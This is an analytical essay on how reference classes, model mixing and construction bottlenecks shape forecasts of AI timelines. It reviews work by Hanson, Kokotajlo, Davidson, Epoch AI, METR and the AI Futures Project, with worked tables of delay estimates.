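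In the comments, Hanson denied trying to end the discussion and described the two views as ends of a continuum. Outside views rely on easily seen features that are widely known to be useful, while inside views rely on less visible features and longer chains of inference. He suggested asking how well concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improvement" had served others who used them. Hanson later told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. He also asked for concrete outside-view models of why AI might come soon.

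Yudkowsky has the better case against treating a handful of analogies as statistics. But Hanson's challenge also applies to causal reasoning, because Simon and Moravec reasoned about causes and still predicted dates that were decades too early. Weak, vague predictions also do little to help someone plan for a particular year.

### Kokotajlo's proposal to drop the term

Part of the dispute is about words. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, argued in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) that people had stretched "outside view" to cover almost any indirect argument. Besides reference classes, they used it for extrapolated trends, averages of several methods, deference to experts, and the feeling that a claim is too strange to be true. Kokotajlo listed Cotra's estimate of the computation needed for human-level AI among both the things people call outside views and the things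 they call inside views. He roughly guessed that only about a fifth of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class, yet all of them benefited from the good reputation of reference class forecasting. He wanted people to name the method they were using.

One reviewer replied that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a useful term, and that it is enough to ask what someone means by it. Another reader kept both terms because they distinguish arguments based on patterns from arguments based on mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the milder version of the proposal sensible but stood by the original version.

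Kokotajlo distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which has fewer cases and looser similarities. The distinction is useful whichever term people prefer. The cost records of 53 technologies form a reference class, while the electrification of factories and the plans for Mars are closer to analogies. They can show how a forecast might fail, but not how often such forecasts fail.

### Similar mechanisms and held-out cases

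A forecaster can choose a class by grouping cases where progress has the same causes. Solar panels and reactors do not belong together merely because both produce energy. This test eliminates many bad classes, but it relies on the forecaster's theory of what causes progress, which is an inside view. The theories are also incomplete, since neither unit size nor conflicts between parts explained most of the differences in how fast technologies improve.

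A forecaster can instead test a way of grouping cases by hiding each case in turn and predicting it from the rest of its group. The table shows the results of this test for Flyvbjerg's six types of energy project, where each type's mean cost overrun is predicted from the average of the others in its group.

| Grouping | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All six types together | 47 |
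| Nuclear and hydroelectric; the other four | 19 |
| Nuclear, hydroelectric and fossil-fuel; wind, solar and transmission | 30 |

The second grouping does best, but it is also the one a person would choose after seeing the overruns. Someone who sorted the projects by typical plant size, without knowing the overruns, would probably have put fossil-fuel plants with the other large ones. That grouping still beats a single class, although its error is 50% larger than the second grouping's. Six types are too few to support a firm conclusion, and a grouping that works for power plants might not work for AI.

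### Fixing the class in advance

The gap between 19 and 30 points illustrates Yudkowsky's 2005 complaint that people who know what answer they want will find a reference class that gives it. Forecasters can guard against this by writing down the class, the measure and the rule for including cases before they look at outcomes.

Denain and Rivière's study of robot production shows why readers might want forecasters to publish their rule for choosing cases beforehand. The study gives a range of 1.4 to 2.2 for how much sudden demand speeds up production, excluding synthetic rubber and small drones as less comparable. With all six cases, the range is 1.2 to 4.7. The exclusions removed both the highest and the lowest figure, so they do not look like an attempt to reach a particular answer, but a rule published beforehand would have removed the doubt.

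AI forecasters can no longer choose between "computing" and "physical technology" in complete ignorance of the outcomes, because they already know that computing improved faster. To limit the resulting bias, they can use collections that other people compiled for other purposes, such as the Santa Fe Institute's cost records, or ask someone who has not seen the outcomes to sort the cases. Neither step guarantees a good class. A forecaster who had committed to "energy" in 2009 would have been badly wrong about solar power, even though the choice was unbiased.

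### Mixing classes

If several classes survive these tests, the forecaster can keep them all. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) encouraged people to speak of "an" outside view instead of "the" outside view, which suits a question with several classes. A weighted mixture of two classes is

P(E) = w × P(E|A) + (1 − w) × P(E|B)

where w is the weight on class A. The best-known example in AI forecasting is Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson's introduction to the report defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. That is a demanding version of the software milestone.

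Davidson deliberately used very little information about AI. As Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains, the model treats the search for AGI as a series of trials, each of which may succeed. In the simplest version each year since 1956, when the field began, is one trial. If f is the probability of success in the first year, then after n years of failure the probability of success within the next m years is

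m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

Reference classes help to set f. According to Issawiki, Davidson used four, including ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build, developments that transformed work and society, and notable mathematical conjectures. The table shows the formula's results for three illustrative values of f, counting 64 years of failure by 2020.

| First-year probability (f) | Success within the first 50 years | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
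|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 34% | 9% | 33% |
| 1 in 300 | 14% | 4% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1.5% | 7% |

A tenfold difference in f changes the 2036 result only sixfold, because all three versions include the same 64 years of failure. Davidson also counted trials by researchers' work and by computation, which raises the probability of early success because both have grown quickly. The overall estimate was about 8% by 2036 and about 20% by 2100, with other plausible choices giving 1% to 18% and 5% to 35% respectively.

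One reader of the Epoch AI explanation called the method useless because a "first trial" has no clear meaning and so can't be given a sensible probability. The second column of the table partly addresses this objection, since a person who cannot say how likely AGI was in 1956 may still have a view on how often ambitious research goals succeed within 50 years. But that frequency depends on which goals count as ambitious, so the forecaster still has to choose a reference class before estimating it.

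A more serious weakness is that the model counts only complete success. With an f of 1 in 300, it gave a 4.2% probability of AGI by 2036 as of the end of 2020. Six more years without AGI would reduce that to 2.6% at the end of 2026, even though AI improved greatly in those years. The reference class of conjectures has also changed, since AI now proves theorems that only people could prove before. Davidson's figures are therefore best read as a baseline from before the recent progress, and a forecaster should expect to adjust them a long way.

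### A software question and a physical one

Suppose a forecaster asks whether, by the end of 2030, AI will be able to do all of an accountant's computer work for less than an accountant's pay. The price of computation has been very predictable, but it fails the test of mechanism because it covers only a component of what the question asks about, which is a whole job. Two better reference classes remain.

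For a forecast about accounting, one candidate is benchmark trends, which measure abilities the job needs. Simple extrapolation did as well as individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, but benchmarks are tidier than jobs. The other candidate is the record of dated predictions that software would take over an entire occupation, such as radiology or driving. Like accounting, these jobs include rare cases and responsibility for mistakes. The record is dismal, as Brooks's chart of driverless-car predictions shows, but people collected these predictions partly because they were famous. Spreadsheet errors are also easier to catch and correct than driving errors.

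Suppose the benchmark trend implies a probability of 80% and the record of whole occupations implies 10%. Equal weights give 45%. A forecaster who puts three-quarters of the weight on benchmarks gets 62.5%, and one who puts three-quarters on occupations gets 27.5%. Forecasters who mix the classes no longer have to agree on which one is right, but they can still disagree about the weights, and here that disagreement makes a difference of 35 percentage points.

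Weights are useful because the forecaster can update them on new evidence. Suppose the forecaster also asks whether AI will prepare a small firm's complete annual accounts without correction by the end of 2027, and benchmarks give this a probability of 70% while the other class gives it 20%. If it happens, Bayes' rule raises the weight on benchmarks from 50% to 78%, and the forecast for 2030 rises to 64%. If it does not happen, the weight falls to 27% and the forecast to 29%. This works only if the forecaster writes down what each class implies for the earlier event.

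Choosing a reference class is harder for a physical question, such as whether AI will have doubled yearly housing construction in the United States by 2040.

| Candidate class | What it has in common with the question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-produced devices, such as solar panels | Robots could become cheap in the same way | Says little about building work on site |
| Wartime production | Factories might have to expand suddenly | Governments paid, and the goods were not houses |
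| Electrification of factories | Firms had to reorganize their work | One case, so closer to an analogy |
| Improvements to existing buildings, such as insulation | Crews adapt the work to each site | Few measured outcomes |

None of these classes passes every test, and none covers permits or the supply of land. Dividing the question into parts with better records is more useful than mixing the classes. The weights in a mixture would rest almost entirely on judgment, and no one has scored enough forecasts of AI's physical effects to correct them.

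### Splitting the forecast by layer

Forecasting each layer of AI separately gives closer comparisons. Chip forecasts can draw on decades of chip data, and recent data-center campuses are better guides to the next campus than either power stations or microprocessors in general. The forecaster still has to choose between reference classes within each layer. For example, a forecast for a campus must allow for much larger overruns if the campus is classed as a building than if it is classed as a fossil-fuel plant.

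The forecaster also has to combine the layers. Suppose the software milestone needs algorithms, chips, data centers and electricity, and each has an 80% chance of being ready by a certain date. If the four are independent, the chance that all are ready is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If they always succeed or fail together, it is 80%. Kahneman and Tversky point out that people planning a building underestimate the chance of a delay, because each possible delay is unlikely even though at least one often occurs.

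Treating the layers as a list of requirements may be wrong. Better algorithms could make up for a late power plant, so the true figure could exceed 80%. But a loss of investor confidence could delay chips, buildings and power at once, much as US utilities canceled reactors across the country in the 1970s when electricity demand grew more slowly than forecast. Algorithmic progress might then slow too if researchers had too few chips for their experiments.

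A forecaster would again have to judge from past cases how far that would happen, and few are suitable. Perhaps the closest is AI between 1960 and 1990, when, by Moravec's account, the computers available to researchers hardly got faster and AI advanced slowly. But those researchers had far less data than developers have now, and no AI agents to help them.

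## How many years does the choice add to or take from timeline estimates?

In a simple model with illustrative inputs, the software milestone arrives one to three years later if construction slows down than if it keeps pace, or seven years later if algorithms also depend heavily on computation. The physical milestone can be delayed by much more, because faster progress elsewhere cannot make up for slow construction.

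### The software milestone

Suppose AI will reach the software milestone when developers have 10,000 times as much effective compute as they have today. If algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of a each year and the amount of computation by a factor of c, the wait is

years = ln(10,000) / ln(a × c)

In the computing-like case, algorithms improve sixfold a year and computation grows fourfold, so effective compute grows 24-fold. In the other two cases, construction problems cut the growth of computation to 1.5-fold a year, roughly what better chips would provide if spending stopped rising. These two cases differ in how much algorithmic progress depends on computation for experiments. The table also shows the wait for a smaller and a larger gap.

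| Case | Computation | Algorithms | Wait for 1,000 times | Wait for 10,000 times | Wait for 1 million times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction keeps pace | 4-fold | 6-fold | 2.2 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| Construction slows, algorithms unaffected | 1.5-fold | 6-fold | 3.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| Construction slows, algorithms slow too | 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 4.6 years | 6.1 years | 9.2 years |

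Slow construction adds 1.3 years to the time needed to close the 10,000-fold gap if algorithmic progress is unaffected, and 3.2 years if the yearly gain from algorithms falls to threefold. If algorithmic progress slowed by the same proportion as the growth of computation, the wait would be 9.9 years, which is 7 years longer than in the computing-like case.

Slow construction lengthens the wait by 45% if algorithmic progress is unaffected and by 111% if it slows to threefold. These percentages are the same whatever the size of the gap, so people who think AI is far from the milestone should expect a longer delay in years than people who think it is close.

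The delay also depends on when the slowdown begins. Companies have already ordered chips and begun construction for the near future, so computation might keep growing fourfold a year for another two years. Developers would cover most of the gap in that time, and the slowdown would add only about 5 months if algorithmic progress were unaffected, or a year if it slowed to threefold a year.

A mistake about algorithms can matter as much as one about construction. The Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra's 2020 forecast made impressively accurate assumptions about computing but gave a date about 20 years too late. A passage from the post, quoted in a comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's review of AI 2027, attributes much of the error to underestimating algorithmic progress, which was 200% a year instead of the assumed 30%. If the gain were 30% instead of sixfold,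 the wait in the computing-like case would be 5.6 years.

### The physical milestone

Suppose changing the physical economy takes five years of building after the software is ready, or ten if the schedule overruns by 100%.

| Case | Software milestone | Physical milestone, building on schedule | Physical milestone, building takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction keeps pace | 2.9 years | 7.9 years | 12.9 years |
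| Construction slows, algorithms unaffected | 4.2 years | 9.2 years | 14.2 years |
| Construction slows, algorithms slow too | 6.1 years | 11.1 years | 16.1 years |

The software dates in the table differ by 3.2 years and the physical dates by 8.2. Before the software milestone, better algorithms can partly make up for slow construction. If computation grows 1.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, it takes about 20 months to double instead of 6, but the wait for the milestone grows by only 45% if algorithms keep improving. In the building phase, work that takes twice as long doubles the wait.

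An overrun of 100% is severe. The nuclear plants in Flyvbjerg's data took 65% longer than planned, which would stretch five years to a little over eight. The gigawatt data centers took 10–30% longer, which would stretch five years to 5.5–6.5.

The planned length of the building phase is even less certain. Factory owners needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, while a company might convert a car plant to make robots in less than a year. The phases could also overlap. If companies started building two years before the software was ready, every physical date in the table would be two years earlier.

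### Mixing the cases

A forecaster who takes several cases seriously can combine them as they would reference classes, by taking a weighted average of the probabilities each case gives for reaching the milestone by a certain date. The example below combines the earliest and latest physical dates from the table with a third case, in which AI spreads as slowly as electric power did in factories. In each case, the time to the milestone has a lognormal distribution with a σ of 0.4, so it has about a two-thirds chance of falling within a factor of 1.5 of the median.

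| Case | Weight | Median wait | Chance within 12.4 years | Chance within 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast software, building on schedule | 50% | 7.9 years | 87% | 98% |
| Slow software, building takes twice as long | 25% | 16.1 years | 26% | 61% |
| Slow spread through the economy | 25% | 40 years | Under 1% | 2% |
| Mixture | 100% | 12.4 years | 50% | 65% |

The weighted average of the three medians is 18 years, but the median of the mixture is 12.4 years, and the milestone has a 65% chance of arriving within 18. The average is too high because it counts all 40 years of the slowest case. The mixture's median depends only on the probability of arrival by a given date in each case, and in the slowest case that probability is close to zero for the first 12 years, whether its own median is 40 years or 80.

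The mixture's mean is 19.5 years in this example. If the slowest case had a median of 80 years, the mean would rise to about 30, but the mixture's median would still be 12.4. The median would rise to about 23 years, however, if the fast case had a weight of 25% and the slowest one 50%. A forecaster who needs only a median therefore has to judge how likely the slow case is, but not exactly how slow it would be.

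Published forecasts often have long right tails of this kind. The 2023 version of Epoch AI's Direct Approach model gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, a 50% chance by 2029 and a 90% chance by 2084. The model limits both the share of world output that a company can spend on training and the total gain from better algorithms. If a simulation reaches those limits before it has enough effective compute, progress slows sharply. In 9% of the simulations, transformative AI had not arrived by 2100, so a mean date would depend heavily on guesses about what happens after that.

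### Published estimates of the delay

Several groups have estimated how much their dates would change if computation grew more slowly or if AI contributed less to AI research. Whitfill and colleagues forecast the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured in hours of expert work. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* forecasts how much computing one company can accumulate. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts when AI will automate AI research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the project's main model, which Lifland and Kokotajlo used to adjust the dates in their scenario.

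| Source | Milestone | What changed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | Month-long tasks, done correctly 50% of the time | Computation grows as OpenAI projected | 4 years (2029 to 2033) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Month-long tasks, done correctly 80% of the time | Computation grows as OpenAI projected | 7 years |
| Epoch AI | One company with $1 trillion of computing | Larger projects take longer to complete | About 5 years (2030 to 2035) |
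| Lifland and Kokotajlo | Full automation of coding | Training computation and staff grow more slowly | Over 6 months (late 2027 to mid-2028) |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo | Superintelligence | Training computation and staff grow more slowly | 1 year (mid-2029 to mid-2030) |
| AI Futures Model | "Superhuman coder" | Weaker feedback, slower inputs and other updates | About 5 years (January 2027 to December 2031) |

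Whitfill and colleagues get long delays because algorithmic progress in their model slows in proportion to the growth of computation. Since task length depends on both, they conclude:

future growth in task length = past growth in task length × (future growth in computation / past growth in computation)

If computation grows half as fast, task length also grows half as fast. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, reported in September 2025, computation would keep growing quickly until about 2028 and then slow down, and growth in task length would slow with it. Harder milestones would be delayed more because more of the progress toward them would have to come after the slowdown begins.

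The rule requires task length to rise with training computation at a steady rate on a logarithmic scale. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members used similar algorithms but different amounts of computation. A single slope fitted both families well, though the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. If the leveling off is real, the delays would be longer, and models would reach 50% reliability on week-long tasks seven years late instead of two.

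The assumption about research staff matters much less. In a version of the model where staff also contribute to algorithms and their number keeps growing at the usual rate, halving the growth of computation slows the growth in task length by about 45% instead of 50%.

Recent progress may have reduced these delays. Whitfill and colleagues started from a trend in which the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every four. In spring 2026, AI could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes 80% of the time. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take 5.7 more doublings. That would happen around spring 2028 at the faster rate and in the second half of 2029 at the slower one. On the faster trend, AI would complete month-long tasks at that success rate at about the time OpenAI expected its computing growth to slow, and most of the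 seven-year delay would disappear.

Epoch AI expects the delay because investors want to see what one stage of spending earns before they pay for the next. The wait gets longer as projects grow. Renting chips takes almost no time, buying them takes about six months, building a data center takes one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year.

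OpenAI had about $15 billion of computing when Epoch AI made this estimate, and reaching $1 trillion requires fewer than two tenfold increases. One extra year per tenfold increase would add less than two years. Epoch AI gets five years because it assumes the delays accumulate, but it notes that the increase in lead times could be much smaller. Training runs can take chips from other uses for a year or two, so a delay in acquiring $1 trillion of computing would not necessarily delay the software milestone by as long.

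*GATE* (2025), another Epoch AI model, leaves out these lead times. It describes a loop in which AI automates work, the economy grows, and investors spend more on AI. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, GATE's median settings predict AI that can do almost everything in 2034. But GATE also implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately. No one could turn that much money into working data centers at once, and Epoch AI's article on lead times calls the implication dubious.

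### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model allows research by AI systems to speed up further AI progress. In the December 2025 version, each round works as follows:

1. AI does a growing share of a company's coding, so researchers can set up more experiments.
2. The number of experiments also depends on how much computation is available.
3. Research progress depends on the number of experiments and on "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them.
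4. Better algorithms and more training computation produce more capable AI, which then does more of the coding and improves in research taste.

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* extends the trend in task lengths to set a date for the "automated coder", which could replace a company's whole coding staff. According to a summary in the comments on the model, its default setting for how easily coding labor can replace experiment computation corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87. This is just below 1, the value at which the ceiling on research output disappears. The forecasters therefore assume that computation will eventually limit research, but less strictly than Whitfill and colleagues do.

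The five-year delay in the table is relative to the model behind AI 2027, using Lifland's median inputs. About two years come from a smaller speed-up of research by AI, partly because the old model left out diminishing returns. Slower growth in computation and staff adds about a year, as does accounting for the computation that experiments need. Other changes to the inputs add another year. The weaker feedback from AI to research therefore accounts for about as much of the delay as the two changes involving computation combined.

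The shape of the trend in task lengths matters even more. Kokotajlo assumes that each doubling takes less time than the last. With a constant doubling time and no other changes, the automated coder would arrive five years later, in 2034 instead of 2029. If the doubling time were constant but only four months, the coder would arrive in 2030.

Lifland's overall forecast had a long right tail, with a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that computation and staff grow more slowly in the later years of its projections, so if AI does not reach the milestone while both are growing fast, it could take much longer.

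Thomas Kwa built a simpler model with deliberately conservative assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a median of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research and development. In December 2025, Kokotajlo forecast 2031 for an AI researcher that could replace all human researchers. The milestones differ slightly, but the comparison suggests that more cautious assumptions about feedback need not add many years. Both forecasts depend on companies continuing to add computation.

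### How the forecasts moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because of new evidence about AI's abilities. Both forecasters expected the length of tasks AI can complete to double faster than they had previously estimated. Kokotajlo also lowered the length of task he thought an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one.

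According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group began in August to combine its task-length method with two others, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would amount to an automated coder. On these estimates, the gain would have to rise from 1 to 19, which would take 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

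Each forecaster weighted the three methods to produce a single distribution. Kokotajlo found that all three gave almost the same date. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for each method and, according to the update, the forecasters may have been biased toward their earlier views.

The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%.

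Lifland and colleagues now expect an AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work, a demanding version of the software milestone, before 2028.

Further acceleration contributes little to their 2027 date. When they extended the recent improvement in AI's research taste without any extra feedback, they got July or September 2027. The full model, limited to simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives February 2027. Feedback accounts for only part of this 5-to-7-month difference, because some of it comes from a higher estimate of AI's current research taste. If AI is as close to this milestone as they think, there is also little time for slow construction to delay it.

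### Why the delays could be shorter or longer

Slow construction would matter less if AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that research labor has already roughly doubled the speed of progress, even though growth in computation has not accelerated. Davidson thinks this rules out the view that a shortage of computation would cancel almost any gain from extra labor. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Davidson still considers it plausible that computation will become a bottleneck later, or that some algorithms work only in larger training runs.

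In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts that AI labor caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic may also have given its researchers much more computation for experiments, which would make sense if AI was making them more productive. A model by Ryan Greenblatt implies that doubling the usual computation for experiments would by itself make progress 24% faster. If extra chips caused much of the recent acceleration, a slowdown in construction would delay progress more than Lifland and colleagues assume.

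Tadepalli also thinks the estimates of how much AI helps researchers are too high. Informal polls at Anthropic put the speed-up as high as 12-fold. By Tadepalli's calculation, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. Researchers surveyed at OpenAI would have given up far less to keep their models, and their answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold. The surveys covered different companies, so both results could be right, but the difference is large enough to change the forecast.

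Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence covers only AI research, and that after automating it, AI may need data from other kinds of work before it can do them well. The AI Futures Model leaves out AI's possible help with designing and making chips, which could shorten later delays. The AI Futures group's dates also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't account for new regulation or an agreed pause.

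Some people expect a much longer wait for reasons unrelated to construction. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* gives only about a 30% chance that AI will automate all remote work within ten years. It predicts that AI will become slower and more expensive as it takes on longer tasks that involve taking actions and handling images as well as text. Even if algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, the slowdown in the worked example would add about 9 years for someone who expects the software milestone in 20 years at current growth rates, compared with 1.3 years for someone who expects it in three.
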